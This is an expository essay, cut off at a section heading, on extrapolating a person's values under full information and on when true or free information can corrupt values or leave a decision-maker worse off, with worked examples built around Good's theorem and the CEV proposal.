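# Corrupting and destabilizing information in the extrapolation of a person's values

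## What is it to extrapolate a person's values, and why should more knowledge help?

To extrapolate a person's values is to work out what that person would want under better conditions, usually with more knowledge, more time to reflect and more self-control. Philosophers, who also call the procedure idealization, have used it to define what is good for someone. Some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed using it to set the goals of a very powerful AI. In both uses, the procedure starts from the actual self, the person as he or she is now, and arrives at an idealized self, a hypothetical version of that person who knows more and thinks better. The idealized self's wants then have authority for the actual self, even where the actual self wants something else.

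The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky describes the failure in several ways: the empty box will disappoint Fred, he will predictably wish he had chosen the other one, he only ever wanted "the box containing the diamond", and he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and the want behind it his volition. Inferring the volition from the decision already requires a hypothetical Fred who knows where the diamond is, but he is so close to the real Fred that we simply say Fred wants box B.

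### Theories that use an idealized self

Moral philosophers took this step long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately imagined them. Sidgwick observed that some conduct changes what people desire, so that a man comes to prefer his lesser good and may die content with it. He therefore relied on the judgment of the present self, given this foresight, rather than that of the later, altered self.

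In 1952, Roderick Firth applied the idea to moral judgment. He held that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly and has no stake in the matter. In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. What is good for A is what this informed version of him, A+, would want A to want. In Railton's example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), holds that values are exactly the things that people like us would tend to value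 under ideal conditions.

Yudkowsky extended the procedure from one person to humanity. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would act on what people would want if they "thought faster", which covers thinking longer and better, and were more the people they wished they were, free of motives they disown, such as a hatred that Fred would be horrified to find in himself. They would also have "grown up farther together", so that the extrapolation includes the influence of other people. The AI would act where the resulting wishes are predictable and agree, and leave options open elsewhere. People's wishes would also settle which of their desires the procedure should count and whether the procedure should be rewritten or replaced.

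The condition that matters most here is that people "knew more". This can mean adding as little as one fact about a box. But Yudkowsky also imagines a Fred who is a hunter-gatherer with no notion of computers, and asks what this Fred would want the code of an AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and would have to reject many of his society's beliefs. Different runs of the same education would probably produce Freds who wrote different code. The essay leaves open whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. It uses "distance" as a rough measure of how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the actual self. Fred would readily agree about the diamond, so the distance there is short. A want is at medium distance if he would accept it only after long education and argument, and at long distance if he would find it incomprehensible. A later restatement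 on a reference site for AI alignment, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, goes to the far end of this scale by supposing that people know everything the AI knows. The same page describes CEV as too difficult a target for the first advanced AI.

### Why add knowledge at all?

One reason is that knowledge corrects mistakes about means. Fred wants the diamond but has a false belief about how to get it. Lonnie wants to feel better but is wrong about what will help. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives another stock example, a man who wants gin and is about to drink petrol because he believes it is gin. In each case, the person's end stays the same as they learn more, so we can use that end to check that the information helped.

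The other reason is more ambitious. If a person wants something without knowing all the relevant facts, one can always object that some further fact would have changed that want. Full information, the condition that the idealized self knows all the facts relevant to its choices, removes this objection. This argument applies to what people want for its own sake as well as to their choice of means.

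David Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, develops this ambitious reason in two ways. He prefers the first, which draws on Sidgwick's phrase "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Someone who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. A desire is for the thing itself only if it would survive an accurate picture of that thing, including what living with it would feel like. The second way is Humean. If the job of reason is to find out what is true, then reason has influenced a desire as far as it can when the desire is formed in light of all the truths. The two versions require different amounts of knowledge. A forecast needs only the facts that show what the options would be like, which is why, Sobel points out, Lewis asks for accurate powers of imagination and not for every true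 proposition. The Humean version sets no obvious limit on what the idealized self should know, so it exposes that self to far more information.

Fred's case supports adding only knowledge about means. He wants the diamond both before and after he learns where it is. Suppose he learned instead how miners had dug the stone out, and stopped wanting diamonds. If he already cared about miners, this would be one more correction, made in light of a concern that stayed the same. If no existing concern explained the change, we could not use his original wants to judge whether he had improved. Xuanpu Zhuang (2025) points out in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Lonnie's case has the same limit, because clear liquids are only a means to health. Zhuang substitutes David, who is miserable abroad and does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment.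 A fully informed David might have come to love music. Zhuang argues that it is hard to see why this should make the festival good for the actual David, who may have no feeling for music at all.

Sobel answers cases like this by arguing that someone who would love butter pecan ice cream on first tasting it already has a real connection to that flavor. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. This seems right when the information reveals how the person is already disposed to react, but it helps less when the information changes those reactions. Even the ice cream test has this problem to a small degree. One taste affects the next, so Sobel's taster cleanses the palate between flavors and varies their order. It is much less clear what could remove the effects of earlier information from a mind that has taken in everything. Sobel had earlier pointed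 out that a person who has sampled many kisses in order to compare them can no longer learn what any of them would be like as a first kiss.

### How a truth could do damage

Learning something corrects a person's beliefs, but it can also change their mood, attention and desires in ways unrelated to that correction. The worry about extrapolation is that some truths or arguments would improve the idealized self's beliefs while making it a worse judge of what the actual self should want. Railton conceded something close to this in a footnote, where he wrote that giving a person the knowledge needed to reveal his real interests may disturb the psychology that one is trying to measure. He compared this to the way asking people about their preferences tends to shift those preferences, and concluded that the problem called for caution and a "perturbation theory" but did not justify skepticism.

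The damage could take at least three forms. One is conversion, by argument or by experience. Suppose a father cares above all about his children and has no wish to try heroin. To compare his life with a life on heroin using a perfect forecast, his idealized self must know exactly how the drug feels. That knowledge might do what the drug itself often does and make him want heroin more than he wants to see his children, even though he has made no factual mistake. Corrupting information is a truth or argument that changes a person's values in a way that does not count as an improvement.

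Another form is injury. Full information includes what the victims of every massacre went through, and an idealized self who took this in vividly might end up traumatized rather than wise. The remaining form is loss of motivation through debunking facts, which are facts about the origin or object of a value that seem to remove the grounds for holding it. For example, a woman who has given her life to a cause learns how evolution and upbringing produced the sentiment behind it, and she stops caring about the cause. Yudkowsky writes that everything people say about morality has a physical explanation and that this devalues nothing, but that a "psychological tangle" leads some people who think about it to feel existential emptiness "for no good reason". If he is right, the reaction is a poor guide to value, but an idealized self might still have it. Trauma and debunking are both cases of destabilizing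 information, which weakens a person's ability to value, deliberate or act at all, without necessarily giving them new values.

Is there reason to think that true information ever works like this? The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which it can cause harm. He sorted them by how the information travels (as data, as a general idea, by drawing attention, as a template to imitate, as a signal about the sender, or through an evocative manner of presentation) and by the kind of harm that results. Many of the entries concern harm that passes through other people, such as an enemy who obtains the design of a weapon. Others fall on the person who learns the truth, and several of these match the forms of damage just described:

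- **Temptation, role model and neuropsychological hazards** bear on conversion. A vivid account of a great wine can undo a recovering alcoholic's resolve. People absorb the habits of bad company even when they know it is bad and would rather not. More generally, learning reshapes the brain, and some of the reshaping may be for the worse.
- **Psychological reaction hazards** bear on injury. Bostrom's example is a dying mother whose son has just died in a distant war. If the letter comes late, she dies in peace, and if it comes early she spends her last days in despair.
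- **Mindset and de-biasing hazards** bear on motivation. Bostrom cites Nietzsche's warning that an excess of history can sap the zest for life, and the fear that scientific reductionism strips the world of wonder. He also notes that people may lose confidence, and with it certain social advantages, when they come to see their own abilities accurately.

Bostrom's catalogue is long, but he set out to describe possible harms and expressly did not try to determine how common or serious they are. Some entries have evidence behind them, such as the studies linking news reports of prominent suicides to further suicides, but the passages on Nietzsche and reductionism report only suspicions. Harm to a person's well-being also differs from harm to that person's judgment. The mother's despair is bad for her, though Bostrom adds that on some theories of well-being she is still better off knowing. In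 extrapolation, the self who learns the news is hypothetical and has no last days to be spoiled, so her grief would matter only if it distorted what she wanted.

Two of his categories bear on that question. An evocation hazard arises when a vivid presentation triggers mental processes that dry prose would not, and Sidgwick, Firth, Brandt and Railton all ask for vividness. A neuropsychological hazard depends on how human brains happen to work and would not arise in a better-designed mind. An easy reply is to stipulate that the idealized self has a sturdier mind, but each such stipulation adds to what Yudkowsky calls distance. A being who could learn of every atrocity without being disturbed may be a sound judge of many things, but its wants may not tell us anything about Fred's.

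### Evidence of the good, or what makes it good

How much all this matters depends on the role of the idealized self. Sobel distinguishes between informed desires that track what is good for a person, and so are evidence of a good that is separate from them, and desires that ground it, which means that a thing is good for the person because the idealized self wants it.

Sobel illustrates the difference with an analogy from David Enoch, who doubts that the second kind of theory can justify idealizing at all. People keep their watches in repair because the time does not depend on the watch. If a watch gets wet and stops at noon, its owner ignores it and looks for another. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and there would be no reason to keep water out.

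Someone who treats the idealized self as evidence can handle the heroin case in the way that the owner handles the wet watch. The father's good is whatever it is, exposure to the drug has spoiled a source of information about it, and the sensible course is to consult a version of him who has not had the exposure. A theorist who takes the idealized self's wants to constitute the good cannot say this. If the fully informed father wants heroin above all, then heroin is what is best for him. The theorist can accept that result, or can deny that this father counts as properly idealized. The denial needs some account of what makes the change a distortion, and the account cannot appeal to the father's good, since the theory was supposed to define it. Nor does the demand for a perfect forecast exclude him, because he has one. (Allan Gibbard has pressed a similar point with cases of people whom vivid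 knowledge would change for the worse.)

Railton's position is between the other two. He thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wants. But he identifies the relevant facts as those Lonnie-Plus would use to form his view, so a damaged Lonnie-Plus might use the wrong ones.

CEV's companion theory of ethics is one of the constituting views. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, "right" for a person means the result of running the extrapolation on that person's present mind. A pill that made someone approve of murder would not make murder right, because "right" would still be defined by the mind as it was before the pill. This does not protect against truths and arguments that the extrapolation itself supplies, since their effects are part of the result. Arbital therefore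 adds that the idealized self should consider more arguments only if they are not "hacking my brain", and that the person's own higher-order standards should separate valid arguments from those that merely change minds.

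## When can free information leave a rational decision-maker worse off?

Fred still wants the diamond whatever he learns about the boxes. Decision theorists have proved that in cases like his, where information changes what people believe but not what they want, free information never worsens a person's prospects. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone who already has a probability for a claim should bother to make new observations. But Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the proof to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in a note he never published.

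### The theorem and what it assumes

Good's theorem, also known as the value-of-information theorem, concerns a person who must choose one act from a list. She has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each possible state of the world, and a utility for the outcome of each act in each state. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by her credences, and she chooses an act with the highest expected utility. Before choosing, she can make a free observation. According to the theorem, observing first and then choosing has at least as much expected utility as choosing now, and strictly more unless a single act would be best whatever she observed.

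The proof takes a few lines. Let a* be the act that looks best to her now. Its expected utility is an average of its expected utilities given each possible result E of the observation, weighted by the probability of E. For each result, the act that is best given that result does at least as well as a*, because a* is still on the list. An average of numbers that are each at least as large is itself at least as large, so:

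Σ p(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max Σ p(E) × EU(a | E)

The left side is the average value of the best choice in each case, and the right side is the highest average value that any single choice can achieve across all cases. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize total income. If it can give each state the tax regime that is best for that state, the total will be at least as high as under any single regime for the whole country.

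Suppose a patient has an illness with two possible causes, A and B, and her credence in A is 0.6. A strong drug is worth 10 to her if the cause is A and −10 if it is B. A mild drug is worth 1 either way.

| | Cause A (0.6) | Cause B (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong drug | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Mild drug | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learn the cause, then choose | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |

Without a test, she takes the strong drug and expects 2. With a perfect test, she expects 6.4, so the test is worth 4.4 to her.

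An imperfect test can mislead her and still be worth having. Suppose it is right 80 percent of the time, whichever cause she has. There is a 12 percent chance that the cause is A and the test points to B, in which case she takes the mild drug and gets 1 instead of 10. There is a 32 percent chance that the cause is B and the test detects it, in which case she gets 1 instead of −10. On average, the gains exceed the losses by 2.44, which raises her expected utility to 4.44. Good's claim is about this average, and he did not hold that every piece of evidence leads to a better choice.

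Nobody disputes the arithmetic, yet the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false". If he is right, the trouble must lie in the assumptions. Good took for granted that:

- the information is free, so the options and the utility of each outcome are the same with it as without it;
- the person's utilities do not change when she learns it;
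- she ranks acts by expected utility and is certain that she will still do so afterward;
- she has one precise credence in each state;
- she is certain that she will update by conditionalization, which means that her new credence in any claim will equal her old credence in that claim given what she has learned;
- the possible results form a partition, a set of answers of which exactly one is true, and she always learns which one;
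- the states do not depend on whether she looks or on what she chooses;
- her probabilities are countably additive, a condition that matters only when there are infinitely many possibilities.

The case of the father whose perfect knowledge of heroin makes him want it violates the assumption that utilities are fixed, so it needs separate treatment. Even when a person's values don't change, free information can leave them worse off in many ways if the other assumptions fail.

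### Doubt about one's own reactions

A person who reasons perfectly may still doubt that she will continue to do so. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that this doubt is enough to make the theorem fail, even if she never makes a mistake. Whether someone will conditionalize tomorrow is an empirical question, and Neth argues that it would be unreasonable to be certain of the answer. She might have a stroke, or she might learn that she has just taken a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is due for tails after landing heads. If she had started with zero credence in ever misreasoning, she could not take this discovery seriously, because conditionalization never raises a credence from zero. Ramsey had already observed that a person's new knowledge "might for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs".

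In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she does not know, and can see the first toss before she bets. If the first toss lands heads, her credence in heads on the second should rise to 2/3. A small bet on heads, which wins or loses $1, would then be worth 1/3 to her. But she might overreact and make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By the standards she holds now, that bet would be worth −2. Refusing to look leaves her with 0, so she should refuse if she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than 1/7.

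The patient's case works in the same way. If the result of the perfect test arrives as a technical printout, she will be sure of what is printed on it but may draw the opposite conclusion about the cause. She would then take the mild drug when the cause is A and the strong one when it is B, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4. If q is the chance that she misinterprets the result in this way, taking the test is worth 6.4(1 − q) − 3.4q, or 6.4 − 9.8q. This is less than 2, the value of choosing without the test, when q exceeds about 0.45. If her only possible error were to take fright and choose the mild drug whatever the printout showed, q would have to exceed about 0.81.

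These thresholds are high because the information is so valuable to her. Neth proves more generally that if a person's errors are unrelated to which act is really best, then however small the chance that she will fail to conditionalize, there is some decision before which she should refuse free information. Neth constructs such a decision from a bet whose odds fall between the credence she ought to end up with and the one she might reach by mistake. The proof doesn't show that people face many such decisions. Neth suggests everyday examples, such as a patient who sees a blood marker rise within the normal range and demands needless tests, or a teacher who knows which student wrote a paper and gives too much weight to that student's last grade.

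Free information can also cause trouble when nobody makes a mistake. As Neth mentions in a footnote, Good found in 1974 that his own argument does not carry over to deciding whether someone else should learn something. Suppose the patient's doctor shares her credence of 0.6 in cause A and is considering whether to show her the result of an old test. The doctor thinks the test is no better than a coin flip, while the patient thinks it is 90 percent reliable. If the result points to B, she will conditionalize and switch to the mild drug. Seeing the result raises her expected utility from 2 to 5.42 by her own credences, but lowers it to 1.5 by the doctor's, because half the time she will give up the better drug for no reason.

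Extrapolation partly shares this structure, since whoever designs the procedure decides what the idealized self will learn. If the idealized self starts from the actual self's credences and updates them correctly, the actual self has no reason to object as the doctor does, but a designer with different credences might.

### Caution and imprecise beliefs

Good also assumed that rational people maximize expected utility. Some philosophers reject this assumption because it leaves too little room for caution. Their usual evidence is a set of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) presents as a choice among lotteries with 100 tickets. The last column gives each lottery's value to a cautious person of the kind described below.

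| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| L2 | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 990.1 |
| L3 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 12.1 |
| L4 | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 20 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because L1 is safe, but prefer L4 to L3, where neither option is safe. No matter what utilities we assign to money, these preferences can't both maximize expected utility. The two choices differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option is chosen.

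A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak permits both preferences. One can calculate an expected utility by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak first transforms this probability with a function r that represents the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of every uncertain improvement. If her utilities match dollar amounts, L2 is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1 to her, so she chooses L1.

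Now suppose she can find out, before choosing between L1 and L2, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, L2 is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and she will switch to it. If it is not, both lotteries pay $1,000. Looking therefore amounts to choosing L2, which she currently thinks is worse. She would pay up to $9.90 not to look, even though she knows she will not misread anything. Buchak's explanation is that relevant evidence nearly always carries some risk of leading a person to a worse act than she would otherwise have chosen. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the possible benefit always outweighs that risk, but for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, it may not.

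Decision theorists disagree about whether this counts against Good or against Buchak. Some think avoiding free evidence is so obviously irrational that any theory permitting it must be wrong. Neth replies that this argument loses most of its force because people who maximize expected utility should sometimes avoid evidence too. Buchak suggested, as a compromise, that avoiding evidence may serve a person's goals but still be a failing in her as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this compromise. They argue that if caution is rational, it also applies to the pursuit of accurate beliefs, so a cautious inquirer may do well to avoid some evidence.

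With the same cautious attitude, the patient has no reason to refuse a perfect test. If r(p) = p², the strong drug is worth −2.8 to her and the mild drug 1, so without the test she takes the mild one. With the test she is sure of at least 1 and has a 0.6 chance of gaining 9 more, so her prospects are worth 1 + 0.36 × 9 = 4.24. Free information can leave the lottery player worse off because she learns only part of what matters.

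People with imprecise credences can run into a similar problem. Someone who knows very little about a question may have no exact credence in the answer, and many philosophers represent her state of mind by a set of probability functions. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nothing indicates how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a marble is drawn from. The probability of black is exactly one half, because the proportions of black in the two urns average one half however the colors are divided. A bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white therefore has an expected value of 1.

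If she first learns which urn the coin selected, the proportions no longer cancel. Whichever urn it is, her probability for black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value spreads to the range from −1 to 3. Philosophers call this dilation. If she judges each option by its lowest possible expected value, she will then turn the bet down and get 0. Since she can foresee this, she would pay anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn it was. Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004), likewise argued that people whose uncertainty takes this form are sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what they want to predict.

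Bradley and Steele trace the worst of this to the rule about lowest values. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better according to every probability function in the set. They picture the set as a committee in which Mrs. Black is convinced that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and Mr. White that they are all in the second. Each would welcome learning the urn if he or she could then decide alone. But the committee decides together, and its members will disagree about whether to bet once they learn the urn. For Mrs. Black, learning the urn could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on how the later disagreements turn out, while not learning is worth 1. Neither is clearly better, so both are permissible. Bradley and Steele prove that, in general, a person following their rule may sometimes refuse free evidence, and may even pay to avoid it, but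 never has to.

A more technical exception arises for people whose probabilities are only finitely additive. Neth quotes Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, who wrote in 2008 that they knew of only one theory on which nobody ever pays to avoid free data, and that it requires a single, countably additive probability function. A lottery over all the whole numbers illustrates why. Suppose someone thinks every number is equally likely to be drawn, so that each has probability zero. Two numbers have been drawn, and by symmetry she gives a probability of one half to the second being larger. Whatever the first number is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so looking at it will make her certain that the second is larger. She can foresee that she will then pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second number is larger, though she now values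 that ticket at 50 cents. The example needs infinitely many possibilities and a strange distribution over them, and it has little bearing on cases involving drugs or diamonds.

### Evidence that one cannot identify

The patient always knows what her test result is, but people who rely on their senses do not always know exactly what they have learned. Ahmed and Salow adapt an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a clock has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions. If you glance at the clock, you learn where the hand is to within one position either way. When the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. But you do not know that this is what you have learned, because if you did, you could work out that the hand was at exactly 53.

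Suppose you can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1. Before looking, you would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, looking leaves two even positions and one odd position possible, so you will give even a probability of two thirds, buy that bet and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you will buy the bet on odd and lose. You know all this in advance, so you are better off not looking.

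The example depends on how perception works. If a glance made you nearly certain of the true position and left little credence for its two neighbors, looking would help you. Ahmed and Salow calculate that looking makes you worse off only if each neighbor gets a credence of more than one quarter. Without insisting that human eyesight is like this, they argue that if Good's theorem were a truism, it would not depend on how eyesight works.

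Das's *The Value of Biased Information* describes a case that needs less disputable assumptions. In it, Das is about to look at a wall and smell it. He is 99 percent confident that the wall is red and made of sandalwood. He gives a half-percent chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a half-percent chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood scented with sandalwood perfume. If a trick fools one of his senses, that sense gives him no real evidence and he cannot tell, but the other sense works normally.

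Suppose the wall is white. He learns by smell that it is sandalwood, which rules out the ordinary wood, and his confidence that it is red sandalwood rises to about 99.5 percent. It rises by the same amount if the perfume is fooling him, and to 100 percent if there is no trick. He can therefore be sure beforehand that his confidence will go up, even if he is wrong about the wall. Now suppose he must choose between a sure 0.9925 and a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. Before looking and smelling, he values the bet at 0.99, so he prefers the sure payment. Afterward he would prefer the bet whatever had happened. Judged by his current confidence, he should therefore choose first. The expected loss from looking first is tiny (0.0025), but Das proves that for any inquiry certain to raise a person's confidence in some claim, there is some decision before which it would be a mistake to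 look.

Das reports a 1989 result by the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that even when evidence does not form a partition, free evidence is still worth having if three conditions hold. The evidence must always be true, people who have a piece of evidence must know that they have it, and if two possible bodies of evidence are compatible, one must include all the information in the other. Das's example of two half-fooled senses violates the last condition. The philosopher Kevin Dorst has argued that such violations cannot happen. Das replies that a trick of the light gives no reason to think that a person's sense of smell has stopped working.

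### Other people's reactions

A car dealer's ability to tell good cars from bad ones can lose him a sale, because a buyer who knows about it may refuse to buy. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler takes this case from the economist George Akerlof and adds a game from Martin Osborne in which one player is worse off for learning the truth.

In Osborne's game there are two equally likely states. Player 2 has a compromise move that does fairly well in both, and two specialized moves, each of which is the best available in one state and the worst in the other. When neither player knows the state, Player 2's best choice is the compromise. Player 1 can predict this and cooperates, and both get 2. If Player 2 learns the state and Player 1 knows it, Player 1 expects a specialized move. Cooperating would then earn Player 1 nothing, so Player 1 switches to a defensive move. Player 2 now gets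 at most 1.5, and in some versions of the game almost nothing. Her information is accurate and she reasons correctly, but she is worse off than if she hadn't learned the state, because Player 1 changes moves in response to what she knows.

Das also notes exceptions that involve only one decision-maker. Some concern predictors, as in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of a box depend on an earlier forecast of the person's choice. Looking may then be evidence about the forecast. Others arise when an act causes the state that determines whether the act succeeds. Good excluded such cases by assuming that the state of the world is independent of what the person does.

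### Is the information really free?

Defenders of Good usually reply that the information in all these exceptions is not really free. They are right about some of them. Bradley and Steele imagine someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk when a friend offers to reveal the murderer. The friend asks for nothing in return, but knowing the ending would make reading the novel a different and poorer experience. The information changes the value of an outcome, so it is not free in Good's sense.

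Wheeler answers the reply with a case of dilation in which the information costs nothing. Suppose your probability that Germany will win the next World Cup ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and someone tosses a fair coin. Let F be the claim that Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany loses and it lands tails. The probability of F is one half, because the coin is equally likely to land either way whether or not Germany wins. You must either accept a bet that wins €1 if F is true and loses €1 if it is false, or pay 50 cents. Before seeing the coin, you would choose the bet, which has an expected value of 0. If you see that the coin has landed heads, F is true exactly when Germany wins, so the expected value of the bet ranges from −0.80 to 0.80. If you go by the lowest value, you will pay the 50 cents. You would do the same if you saw tails, so seeing the coin leads you to pay either way, even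 though your options and utilities haven't changed.

This is a good answer to the claim that every exception has a hidden cost, but it relies on the rule about lowest values, which Bradley and Steele give strong reasons to reject. Neth's cases are harder to dismiss, because the people in them have precise credences and maximize expected utility. We could call the danger of overreacting a cost of learning, but if we count everything that makes information unwelcome as a cost, the claim that free information never hurts becomes true by definition.

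The statistician L. J. Savage gave a simpler defense: "the person is free to ignore the observation". Most of the exceptions seem to me to depend on whether that is true. Looking at the printout would not harm the patient if she could still hold herself to the strong drug whenever she could not trust her own reading of it. The cautious lottery player could look and keep to L1 if she could make a plan and stick to it, as Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice allows. But Good's proof is about people who act on the beliefs they have after looking, and once people have learned something, they often cannot act as though they had not.

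Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that avoids this difficulty. They say a rational person will make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so for free, but she does not have to learn the answer herself. The patient could tell her doctor to give her the strong drug if the cause is A and the mild one if it is B, and never look at the printout. She would get the full 6.4 however badly she might have reacted to the news. Fred could likewise tell his helper to bring whichever box has the diamond in it. The principle holds in the clock and lottery cases because a person choosing among such instructions can always choose one that gives the same act whatever the answer is. However, she must know beforehand what she would want done in each case, which is easy when the question is which drug works but much harder when she is trying to find out what to want.

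### Which exceptions apply to an idealized reasoner?

Full information would remove several of the exceptions, even for someone with an unusual attitude to risk or imprecise credences. If a person learns which state she is in, she can choose the act with the best outcome in that state, so in every state she does at least as well as any single act would have done. A cautious person has no reason to object, and neither does Bradley and Steele's committee, which would stop arguing if it learned the color of the marble as well as the urn. The same goes for someone who sees both of the numbers drawn in the infinite lottery. These exceptions could affect a flawless reasoner, but only if she must choose while she knows only part of the truth. They would therefore matter if an extrapolation stopped early, if it let a partly informed version of the person choose what to do, or if some relevant facts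 were still open, such as the results of future chance events.

The clock and wall examples apply to limited reasoners, whose senses can be inexact or mistaken without any sign of it. An idealized self who simply knows the facts does not have this problem. The problem could return if the idealized self had to learn the facts through vivid experiences, some of which might be inaccurate in ways it could not detect.

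Limited reasoners also risk misreacting to information, and full information does not reduce that risk. The patient's test was perfect, but a perverse reaction to it still left her with −3.4. A philosopher who uses the idealized self to define a person's good can stipulate that this self updates correctly, but someone carrying out an extrapolation would have to make sure that it does. Neth points out that any physical reasoner, including an AI, can malfunction. He also argues that even someone who is sure of being rational in the future should refuse free information before some decisions if they are unsure whether rationality requires conditionalization.

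Better reasoning or more knowledge would not help Player 2, because her problem comes from how the other player responds to what she knows. An idealized self that exists only as a hypothesis has nobody to respond to it, so it can know everything without putting off buyers. But if the procedure extrapolates many people together and lets them deal with one another, as Yudkowsky's phrase "grown up farther together" suggests it might, each would know how much the others knew, and some might do better if they knew less.

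## What if learning a truth changes what a person wants?

Player 2 ends up worse off because another player reacts to what she knows, but her goals never change, and neither do those of the patient or the cautious lottery player. So we can use one set of utilities both to predict what each person will choose after looking and to measure how good that choice is. Good's proof depends on this, because a person's later choice is certain to do at least as well as her present one only if she makes it by the same standard we use to score the choice.

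Now suppose that learning a result E would replace her utilities, U, with new ones, V. She would then choose a different act, a_E, the one with the highest expected utility by V. Scored by the utilities she has now, looking first is worth:

Σ p(E) × EU(a_E | E)

Judged by U, looking first can be far worse than choosing now, because an act that is best by V may be terrible by U. We could score by V instead, but she has V only because she looked. Good could reasonably assume that looking doesn't change what she values, but theorists of idealization can't, since many of them want knowledge to change which things people want for their own sake, as when a fully informed David comes to love music.

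### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt gave a detailed account of how knowledge could properly change a person's desires. In the procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt borrowed only those parts of clinical therapies that work through facts and logic. He excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in values from outside. On Brandt's account, a desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational otherwise. He then proposed replacing the word "good" with "rationally desired", which would turn questions about what is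 good into questions of psychology.

The test works well on some desires. Suppose a dog bit a woman when she was four, and she has disliked all dogs ever since. If she reminds herself whenever she meets a dog that very few of them bite, her dislike may fade. Hardly anyone would say that the facts had corrupted her, since they never supported extending her dislike from one dog to all the others.

Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish them, and that these count as rational by his definition. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's craving would then be rational even if he kept drinking after losing his family, job and friends because of it. Sennett suggests three categories of desire: irrational ones, which exposure to the facts weakens; rational ones, which it creates or strengthens; and nonrational ones, which it doesn't affect. The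 philosopher Norman Daniels considered using stronger techniques on clearly mistaken desires, but then someone would have to decide beforehand which desires are mistaken.

The test might also remove too much. Adrian Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism* explains that cognitive psychotherapy tries to modify idiosyncratic associations that people formed in childhood. The dislike of dogs began with such an association, but presumably so did many people's fondness for the food they grew up with, which hardly seems irrational. Piper concludes that Brandt found a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

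### Bribes and digestion

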